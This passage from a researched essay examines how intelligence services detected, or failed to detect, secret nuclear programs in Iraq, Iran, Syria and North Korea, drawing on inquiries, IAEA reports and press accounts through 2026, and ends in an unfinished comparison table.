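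The Butler inquiry nevertheless called the British claim well-founded, because the claim rested on other intelligence about the Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and asserted only that Iraq had sought uranium. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991. It did find that a Ugandan businessman had offered Iraq uranium in 2001, which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned down because of the sanctions. The former head of Iraq's enrichment work said the 1999 visit was meant to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The visit is not in doubt, but the two investigations did not agree about its purpose.

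### The lesson analysts drew from 1991

American analysts had no firm evidence through the 1990s that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had already started. Saddam's obstruction led the inspectors to leave in 1998, which left the analysts with even less information. By 2002 they worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991," as the National Intelligence Council later put it.

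The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear program and obstructed inspectors, and even some of his generals believed he still had forbidden weapons. Analysts erred by treating contrary evidence as more deception. When Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story. The CIA told a senior policymaker that UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories.

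A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this was worse than starting out suspicious. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has a program, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then learns something four times as likely if Iraq has no program as if it has one. The odds should fall to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. A second, independent and equally strong piece of evidence should lower them to 9 to 16, or 36 percent. But an analyst who thinks that Iraq would fake the same evidence if it had a program will stay at 90 percent, however much of it arrives.

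In 12 years, American intelligence produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. A few human sources said he had none, but officers dismissed their reports as disinformation. The Chilcot inquiry found that British officials had not examined the possibility either. Butler's panel also saw signs that British assessments had overreacted to earlier errors, and a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom.

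The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but its members had no mandate to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. Chilcot's team did investigate this, and found that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

Foreign services did little to prevent these mistakes. Several believed that Iraq had forbidden weapons, but they shared Curveball's reports and the memory of having underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The most useful dissent came from people who had different expertise or could inspect sites in Iraq.

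### The inspectors' conclusions in early 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his teams had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He also reported that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger documents were not authentic. He was right on each of these points, and most American agencies had been wrong about the program and the tubes.

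Hans Blix, who led the inspections for biological and chemical weapons and missiles, was more cautious. His inspectors had found no evidence of mobile germ weapons plants, but Iraq still could not account for all the weapons it had made. He did not declare the country disarmed, and asked for months more time to resolve the remaining questions. Intelligence services gave his teams dozens of suspected sites to visit. Blix later said the teams found something at only a few, and none of it involved weapons of mass destruction.

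The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks after the two men spoke. On March 16, Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong and that his agency had a record of underestimating Saddam. The agency had underestimated him, but mostly in the 1980s, when its inspectors could look only where Iraq allowed. In 2003 they could visit any site they chose, while most of the U.S. government's claims came from people without that access.

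## Iran, 2002–2026

In 2002, while American officials were making their mistaken case against Iraq, Iran was building a secret enrichment plant. Over the next two decades, foreign governments, an exile group and private researchers exposed one Iranian nuclear site after another. Because Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could also take their evidence to the IAEA. As far as outsiders know, Iran has never built a bomb, but by June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since.

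### Natanz and Arak

Iran admitted to the IAEA in 2003 that it had been working on centrifuges since 1985. It got its early designs from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Around 2000 it began building a large plant with underground halls near Natanz, in central Iran.

The plant became public on August 14, 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) held a press conference in Washington. The NCRI is the political wing of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group that the United States then listed as a terrorist organization. It named two secret sites and cited sources inside the Iranian government, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). It said Natanz was a nuclear fuel plant with a research laboratory and Arak was a heavy water plant. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium, so it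 can produce plutonium for bombs without enrichment. The group also described front companies buying equipment for the sites, as Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) recount.

The NCRI was right about Arak but wrongly described Natanz as a fuel factory. A fuel factory shapes uranium for use in reactors and cannot make material for a bomb, whereas an enrichment plant can. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite photographs of Natanz and concluded that the site was most likely a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium.

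American intelligence apparently knew this already. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis pieces together a timeline, mostly from the work of the journalist Mark Hibbs. According to Hibbs, American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz since about the end of 2001, based on satellite images and purchasing records. Around June 2002, about two months before the public learned of the finding, the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates of both sites, and a few IAEA staff began studying commercial photographs of them.

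A spy in Khan's network may have helped. Lewis cites a report that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Hansen writes that the CIA recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000. The businessman and his associates confirmed American suspicions about Iran and helped the CIA sabotage equipment bound for Khan's customers. Swiss authorities later arrested them for illegal exports and discovered that they had been working for the CIA.

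Accounts differ on where the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) got its information. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the group, which then garbled them. Daily Alert's *Israel Secretly Recruited Iranian Dissidents to Attack Their Country* summarizes an Israeli version, in which the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off a dissident group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* calls Israel's role "widely believed." The NCRI's own *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) credits the group itself with the discovery.

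More than one of these accounts could be true, since two services may have found the plant separately and the exiles may have had their own informants. Nobody has released documents that would settle the matter, and each side has an interest in taking the credit. The mistake about Natanz suggests a secondhand tip, although an informant who had seen only the construction site could have made the same mistake.

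### Speaking through an exile group

An intelligence service can protect its sources by letting someone else publish its findings. Lewis notes that American officials did not want to say how they knew about Natanz, because that would have shown how much they knew. If exiles make the accusation and credit informants in Tehran, the Iranian authorities may look for traitors there and overlook a spy among their foreign suppliers.

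A government with a poor reputation or an obvious motive may hope that a third party will be more convincing. Israel regards Iran as an enemy and has unacknowledged nuclear weapons, so Iran could easily have dismissed an Israeli accusation. Publicity can also force an ally to act. If Israel did tip off the NCRI, it may have worried that Washington and the IAEA would act too slowly in private, but no document shows this.

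Using a third party has drawbacks. Details may get lost, as they did with Natanz. Listeners may also count the same information twice, once from the exiles and once from the service that briefed them. And an exile group has its own aims. In 2015 the NCRI announced that it had found another secret enrichment site, in Tehran. Independent analysts traced the group's photograph of a heavy security door to the website of an Iranian company that makes safes.

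### What inspectors found in 2003

ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, visited Natanz in February 2003. He saw a pilot plant with about 160 finished centrifuges and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Iran answered that it had broken no rule. It had a case about the buildings, because its safeguards arrangements required it to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

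Inspectors found violations elsewhere. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take swabs, but they still found traces of enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted the tests and agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. It also followed the Additional Protocol from that December until February 2006. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

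The visit to Natanz also led Iran to agree in 2003 to a stricter rule, which required it to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one.

### The 2007 estimate

In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published the main findings of a new estimate on Iran. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. The term "nuclear weapons program" covered bomb design and secret work on uranium, but not the declared enrichment at Natanz, which was still growing and could one day supply uranium for a bomb.

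Two years earlier, the same agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. According to press reports, they changed their view partly because of intercepted conversations in which Iranian officers complained about the halt. Analysts checked whether Iran might have staged the conversations to mislead them, and rejected the idea. In the Iraqi case, by contrast, they had assumed deception whenever the evidence pointed to innocence.

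The estimate hurt the Bush administration's policy by weakening the case for sanctions and military action. Officials published it anyway, partly because their earlier, more alarming judgment was already public and they expected the new one to leak. Israeli officials rejected it and thought Iran had resumed work on a bomb.

Later evidence mostly supports the agencies. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and continued some work afterward, but it found no credible signs of work after 2009. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003.

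The estimate was less reliable on secret enrichment. The agencies thought such work had probably stopped in 2003 and had not resumed by mid-2007, but by then Iran was tunneling into a mountain near the city of Qom.

### Fordow

The tunnels at Fordow became Iran's second enrichment plant. Iran later told the IAEA that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to put a plant there. But satellite photographs show earlier digging, and Iranian papers that came to light in 2018 suggest Iran had planned an enrichment site there before the 2003 halt. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but possibly enough to make uranium for about one bomb a year.

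American officials said in 2009 that they had watched the site for several years but had become confident only early that year that it was for enrichment. Britain and France had been working on the same intelligence, and all three governments kept it secret. An empty tunnel can have many uses, and after Iraq they could not expect others to believe them without proof, so they wanted to wait until the equipment inside the mountain could have no innocent explanation. President Barack Obama had also offered Iran talks, and the finding would be useful if Iran proved uncooperative.

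Iran upset this plan on September 21, 2009, when it sent the IAEA a short letter saying that it was building a second enrichment plant, without giving the location. American officials believed Iran had discovered that Western services knew about Fordow. If the three governments had stayed silent, Iran could have presented itself as having volunteered the information. They briefed the IAEA within days, and on September 25 Obama, British prime minister Gordon Brown and French president Nicolas Sarkozy announced the finding together at a summit in Pittsburgh.

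Inspectors entered Fordow a month later and found no centrifuges. Iran said again that it had declared the plant in time, because in 2007 it had gone back to the old 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that a state could not make that change on its own. Its board censured Iran in November, and the Security Council tightened sanctions the following June. Iran finished the plant anyway and began enriching uranium there under IAEA monitoring around the end of 2011.

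The three governments exposed Fordow more than two years before it produced anything, so their delay did little harm. But they were not free to choose the timing, and they might have waited longer if Iran had kept quiet.

### The archive from Tehran

In January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and as many computer files. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on television on April 30. He wanted President Donald Trump to leave the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on enrichment and very close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew eight days later.

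The papers described a project to build five nuclear warheads. Iran had always denied having such a project, so Netanyahu could fairly say that it had lied. But the papers also showed that Iran had broken up the project in 2003, as the American agencies had said in their 2007 estimate. The papers added far more detail about the past than about the present.

The IAEA could not treat the stolen archive as proof, but it could visit the places mentioned in it. The archive drew attention to old sites at Varamin, near Tehran, and Marivan, in the south. Netanyahu separately named a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, at the United Nations in September 2018. Iran had cleared out Turquzabad by the time inspectors took samples there in early 2019, and it kept them out of Varamin and Marivan until the summer of 2020. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three sites.

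The particles showed that someone had handled uranium at sites Iran had never declared, but not who had ordered the work or where the material had gone. From the particles and other evidence, the IAEA concluded in May 2025 that Iran had run an organized secret program until the early 2000s and had used undeclared uranium in some of it.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over the undeclared sites. In September 2026 the agency reported Iran to the Security Council over the uranium traces, the first such report in 20 years according to International Business Times' *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces* (2026). By then the traces were a minor concern next to Iran's large stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer see.

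### The missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. Until that month, inspectors had known the size of Iran's stockpile precisely. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it.

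Uranium enriched to 60 percent is very close to the 90 percent typical of weapons. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 60 percent, a plant has to remove roughly 988 of the other atoms, and to reach 90 percent it has to remove only about 4 more. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA assumes for planning purposes that 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so this was enough for a little over ten bombs.

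Inspectors stopped work on the first day of the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on July 2. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran canceled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another critical resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran did admit inspectors to some undamaged facilities. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war, and inspections stopped again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in early June, but the IAEA reported that month that it could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium.

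American and Israeli intelligence also disagreed about the uranium. Officials told reporters that an early American assessment suggested Iran had moved at least some of it before the American strikes (Fortune, 2025). Israeli officials thought it was still in place, buried, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of damage assessments. Satellites are of limited help because the uranium is stored in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and a few trucks could carry them all.

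The IAEA thinks a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran kept some of it before the war. In February 2026 the agency noticed in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting a tunnel entrance. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The traffic could mean that Iran was removing the uranium, protecting it or repairing the tunnels.

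Estimates of the damage from the June 2025 strikes varied. Trump spoke of "total obliteration." According to Just Security, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to the program at less than six months, because the bombs had sealed entrances without collapsing the underground buildings. American agencies later estimated a longer delay. They thought that before the strikes Iran could have built a bomb in three to six months, and that afterward it would need nine months to a year, according to a May 2026 Reuters report cited by Middle East Eye. The latter estimate did not change after more than two months of bombing in 2026.

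### Sites that nobody has inspected

On June 12, 2025, the day of the non-compliance finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed it was somewhere in the tunnels. Iran said the plant had been attacked, but the agency could not verify this.

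Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers south of Natanz, is better known, but outsiders understand little more about it. After an explosion wrecked its workshop at Natanz, Iran announced in 2020 that it was building a hall inside a mountain to make advanced centrifuges. It told the IAEA in 2021 that it intended to conduct nuclear activities at the site but has never let inspectors in. Experts think the complex lies almost 100 meters underground.

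Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in the fall of 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* relays this from the Wall Street Journal and adds that Iran may only have been storing them out of reach of bombs. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, September 2026) reported more construction at the mountain that year than ever before. But according to an earlier CSIS analysis, images alone could not establish the site's purpose. Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian had said the same and called for inspectors to visit, while his government was keeping them out.

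A newer site came to light in late November 2026, when the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify tunnels near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, writes that construction had been visible since December 2025 and that the site's purpose is unclear. One analyst told Cook that the entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases. American or Israeli intelligence may have noticed the site earlier, but neither government had announced it. Satellite images can't rule out that the site is a missile base, in which case calling it a nuclear site would be a false alarm.

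Negotiations to end the war were still under way in November 2026. Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

### How exposure affected the program

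Exposure seems to have done most to stop Iran's work on the bomb itself. The American agencies attributed the 2003 halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after the discovery of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. They may have overstated the effect of exposure, because the United States had just invaded Iraq and Iran's leaders had reason to fear being next. But the halt came only about a year after the NCRI's press conference, and Iran does not seem to have restarted the organized program. The reactor Iran planned at Arak never operated either. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete.

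Exposure only slowed enrichment. Iran paused for about two years, then installed thousands of centrifuges at Natanz and later at Fordow. But exposure had turned both secret plants into declared ones, and they lost much of their military value because the inspectors inside would probably have noticed if Iran had started making uranium for weapons. For years afterward, outsiders knew how much uranium Iran had and how far it had enriched it.

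Sabotage and bombing did more to push the program underground. A computer attack on Natanz, known as Stuxnet and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed hundreds of centrifuges around 2010. An arms control expert quoted in Alhurra's *How Mossad’s ‘Foreign Legion’ Breached Iran’s Nuclear Program* thinks Iran needed several years to recover. But Iran started digging at Pickaxe Mountain in response to the 2020 explosion, and in April 2021, after another act of sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 percent. That February, Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors had lost access to its centrifuge workshops. As a result, even before the 2025 strikes, nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had in storage.

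The bombing also gave Iran a new reason to refuse inspections. Iran had declared all three sites that the United States struck in June 2025 (Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan), and inspectors had visited them. A government that sees this may conclude that declaring a site helps its enemies target it. In February 2026, before the second war began, Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and that allowing those safeguards would be inconsistent with its security.

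## Syria's reactor and North Korea's enrichment plant

In 2007 Israel identified a secret Syrian reactor that was almost ready to run, and bombed it without telling the public or the IAEA. North Korea finished a secret enrichment hall in 2010 and then showed it to visiting American scientists, who had not known it was there. The argument for having several developers predicts that a rival service will find such a plant and announce it, but that did not happen in either case.

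### A reactor inside a box

The Syrian reactor stood in the desert near the Euphrates, at a site American officials call Al Kibar and the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. It closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Reactors of this type use carbon dioxide gas to carry off heat and graphite to slow neutrons, which lets them run on natural uranium. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a separate reprocessing plant can extract for bombs. The Yongbyon reactor can make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year.

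In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials told reporters how the Syrians had disguised the building. The reactor hall had much the same outline as the one at Yongbyon, which analysts knew well, so after finishing it the Syrians put thin walls and a light roof around it to make it look like a plain box from above. They built in a canyon and piled up earth to block the view from below. A cooling tower would have given the reactor away, so they piped water from the Euphrates to an underground tank and ran a second pipe back to the river. They also buried the high-voltage equipment, as the IAEA found when it visited.

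American intelligence reports from 2001 showed North Korean nuclear specialists dealing with senior Syrian officials. Analysts reviewed older material and concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they thought the two countries were working on something nuclear, but they did not know what or where. In 2005 they learned that the project was in Deir ez-Zor province. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building near the river, already complete on the outside. They could not tell what it was for, because they could see no large power supply, ventilation system or cooling system, and the only good older images showed the same blank exterior.

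Photographs taken on the ground settled the question in the spring of 2007. Dozens of them showed the building from inside and outside, some from before the Syrians added the outer walls. One showed the top of the reactor vessel, with tubes for fuel and control rods arranged much as they are at Yongbyon. Analysts checked that the photographs showed the right building by matching its windows, doors and a ventilation duct with the satellite images.

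The officials said only that the United States had "acquired" the photographs, but press accounts credit Israel. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that the Mossad got into a Syrian official's laptop at a London hotel in late 2006. David Makovsky, an American expert on the Middle East, wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission in March 2007 and copied files from his computer. The accounts differ on the city and date, but in both the pictures came from a computer that a Syrian official kept or carried abroad.

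The photographs proved that the building held a reactor, but not that Syria wanted a bomb. American agencies told President Bush they believed Syria did want one, because the reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. But they had only low confidence, since they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon. When a reporter asked where Syria would have obtained the uranium fuel, American officials had nothing they could share.

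### Why Israel bombed the site and said nothing

Syria was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Israel or the United States could have taken the photographs to the IAEA. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush writes that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred to expose it together with allies and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, with military force in reserve. Olmert rejected the plan.

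Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and had little time. By early August the Syrians had finished the pump house and pipeline, and American analysts could see nothing left to build. The analysts expected weeks or months of testing but could not rule out an earlier start. Once the reactor was running, an attack could have spread radioactivity along the Euphrates. Announcing the discovery would have given Syria time to strengthen its air defenses or bargain with inspectors while it loaded the fuel. These last points are inferences from Israel's situation, but they would apply to any government that detects a danger shortly before it becomes harder to remove.

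Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007. Israel had announced its bombing of Osirak in 1981, but according to Ben-David (2026), in *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor on brink of creating atomic bomb materials*, it did not formally acknowledge this raid until 2018.

The silence gave Syrian president Bashar al-Assad a way to avoid a war. If Israel had boasted about destroying his reactor, he would have been under pressure to hit back. As long as nobody confirmed what the target was, he could treat it as unimportant. He told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. Bush writes that Olmert asked for total secrecy for this reason, and American officials later gave the same explanation for their silence. Assad did not retaliate. He might have held back even without the secrecy, since Syria was much weaker than Israel and complaining publicly would have drawn attention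 to what it had been building.

On October 10 the Syrians blew up what remained. They later buried the debris and put a new metal building on top. The demolition briefly exposed the concrete reactor vessel and the heat exchanger rooms, giving satellites their best view yet of the interior.

The United States published its evidence on April 24, 2008, more than seven months after the raid had destroyed the reactor. Officials said the risk of war had receded and disclosure would now be useful. They wanted North Korea to give a fuller account of its nuclear work in the talks then under way, and they hoped to increase the pressure on Iran and Syria. The Washington Times (2008) reported that Congress had also pushed for disclosure.

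### What inspectors could still prove

In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the director general regretted that nobody had given the agency the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and took samples that contained particles of processed natural uranium, as well as graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely given the shape and distribution of the particles. Syria also said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant, but satellite images showed that it had connected them to the plant only after the bombing. Syria refused to let the inspectors return or see the debris. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a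 reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month its board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

Full confirmation came only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. The IAEA told its members in September 2026 that Syria had been building a reactor. It had also verified about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal at a previously undeclared site. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), 55 tons of this were in fuel rods, and a plant in Syria had made the reactor's fuel. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) adds that the agency linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities." In 2008, American officials could not point to a fuel supply or a reprocessing plant. The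 new findings strengthen those officials' view that Syria wanted plutonium for weapons, but still include no bomb design.

Israel and the United States had apparently known about the uranium for some time. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that they had closely monitored Site 99 for two years, and that Israeli officials believed it held nuclear material from the reactor project. It seems to be the site where inspectors found the uranium. Israeli airstrikes had buried the site in the days after Assad fell, according to Washington Examiner's *US negotiates deal for removal of nuclear material from covert Syrian site* (2026). L'Orient Today reports that Israel also threatened to bomb it again if the material stayed or Syria tried to reach it. When American officials raised the matter with Syria's new government, it said it had not known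 the material was there. It wrote to the IAEA on July 17, 2026. Private talks worked well in this case because Syria's new rulers wanted good relations with Washington and had nothing to gain by protecting Assad's secret.

Al Kibar is one of the clearest successes in the history of nuclear intelligence, but it gives little support to the claim that rivals expose what they find. Israel had excellent evidence, a strong motive and an international body it could have told, but it chose force because it expected publicity to be slower and less certain to work. Using force in secret also removes a safeguard against error. If Israel had misread the photographs, as American analysts misread Iraq's aluminum tubes, it would have bombed a harmless building, and secrecy would have kept other experts from pointing out the mistake.

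### The accusation of 2002

The United States publicly accused North Korea of enriching uranium long before any outsider could say where. In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret enrichment program. The Americans thought the officials admitted it, but North Korea then denied it for years.

The evidence of a North Korean enrichment program concerned purchases and foreign help. A. Q. Khan, who also supplied Iran, dealt with North Korea in the 1990s. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. These facts showed that the country was interested in enrichment and had begun to acquire the technology, but not that it had a working plant. By 2007 American intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

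Since 1994 North Korea had frozen its plutonium reactor under a deal called the Agreed Framework, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. After the accusation, the United States stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went back to making plutonium. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The accusation was correct that North Korea was already cheating on enrichment, but the confrontation did not reveal an enrichment plant, and it ended outside monitoring of the known reactor.

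### The hall at Yongbyon

On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials took three Stanford University scholars to Yongbyon, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. On all six of his previous trips, North Koreans had denied having any enrichment program, although their government had announced successful experiments in 2009. Hecker writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that he expected a few small cascades, groups of centrifuges connected so that each passes slightly richer gas to the next. From an observation window he saw two long halls full of centrifuges. The chief engineer said there were 2,000 in six cascades.

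Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it held equipment for making reactor fuel. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors and an American technical team in April 2009. The engineer said work on the new plant began that month and finished a few days before the visit. Satellite images showed a building about 120 meters long with a blue roof, in the middle of the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Hecker says the plant went undetected. American agencies may have known more than they told him, but none had publicly disclosed the plant.

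Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. His hosts said they were enriching uranium to 3.5 percent for a small power reactor under construction nearby. He thought that was plausible but calculated that the same machines, connected differently, could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. He was more worried about facilities he had not seen. Iran had needed about 20 years to reach a comparable stage, so North Korea had probably practiced somewhere else first, and it could have another plant as large or larger.

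Nobody outside North Korea knows why it showed Hecker's group the enrichment plant. The North Korean hosts said their superiors had ordered them to, and they hurried the visitors through. North Korea already had a few plutonium bombs and had less reason than Syria to fear an air raid, so it could reveal the plant at little risk and might gain some leverage in negotiations.

### Further plants up to 2026

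North Korea had at least one more enrichment plant. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, point to a 2002 satellite image of a building under construction at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The building was therefore visible from above in the year of Kelly's accusation, but the public did not learn its purpose until 2018, when researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies publicly identified it as an enrichment plant. American intelligence knew of undisclosed sites before it discussed them openly. After his summit with Kim Jong Un in Hanoi in February 2019, Trump told reporters that the North Koreans had seemed surprised by how much the Americans knew.

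In June 2025 the IAEA said it was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon that resembled Kangson. Lewis and Lair found what was probably the same building, with a central hall about 95 meters long. The evidence remained circumstantial until Kim visited a centrifuge plant in June 2026 and state media published photographs. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken during construction and identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating that January. By late October North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension to the plant that Hecker had visited.

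AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong as the places where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four plants were running. The figures need not conflict, because one place can have several plants. No inspector has been in the country since 2009, and nobody outside can say how much uranium the plants have produced. North Korea has kept building even though the IAEA has publicly described each expansion.

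### Why the reactor was easier to identify

Heat matters much more than size, which can't explain the difference because the enrichment hall was longer than the Syrian reactor building. At full power the Syrian reactor would have had to get rid of at least 25 megawatts of heat, which is why it needed pumps and a river. The North Korean engineer said his plant could produce 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Even if each unit took 200 kilowatt-hours, about four times what modern plants use, the centrifuges would have drawn an average of only 180 kilowatts. That is less than 1 percent of the reactor's heat, and an ordinary factory could use as much.

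The Syrians also had to put up a large new building in empty desert, while the North Koreans gutted an old one on a busy site, and only its roof looked different from above.

Foreign suppliers left traces in both countries. In Syria, the traces led to a specific site because North Korean specialists kept traveling and sending cargo there. North Korea's enrichment effort relied on training in Pakistan and purchases through companies in China. Those dealings supported the 2002 accusation, but the goods could have gone to any workshop in the country once they crossed the border.

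The two cases differed most in foreign services' access to people. A Syrian official with photographs of the reactor spent time in Europe, where the Mossad could get at his computer. North Korea gave foreign services few such chances. Hecker saw the centrifuges only because the government invited him, and the IAEA confirmed the second plant at Yongbyon with the help of pictures the government chose to publish.

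## How often intelligence has found secret weapons programs

The table below compares the cases described so far. The detection date is when outsiders roughly understood what the program was, often years after they first became suspicious.

| Case | Start | Detection | Exposure | Decisive source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | 1989 | 1992 | Defector | Yeltsin banned the program, but the military institutes stayed closed |
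| Kyshtym explosion | September 1957 | Vague reports from 1958 | 1976 | Exiled scientist | Moscow admitted it in 1989 |
| Chernobyl explosion | April 26, 1986 | April 28, 1986 | April 28, 1986 | Fallout in Sweden | Moscow admitted it the same day |
| South African test site | By 1977 | About August 1, 1977 | August 8, 1977 | Soviet satellite | No test, but six bombs in the 1980s |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | 1991 | Defector and inspectors | Program ended after the Gulf War |
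| Iraqi weapons alleged in 2002 | None existed | False alarm | 2002–2003 | An invented story and misread purchases | Invasion |
| Iranian plant at Natanz | About 2000 | About the end of 2001 | August 2002 | Apparently satellites and purchasing records | Inspectors got in, and enrichment continued |
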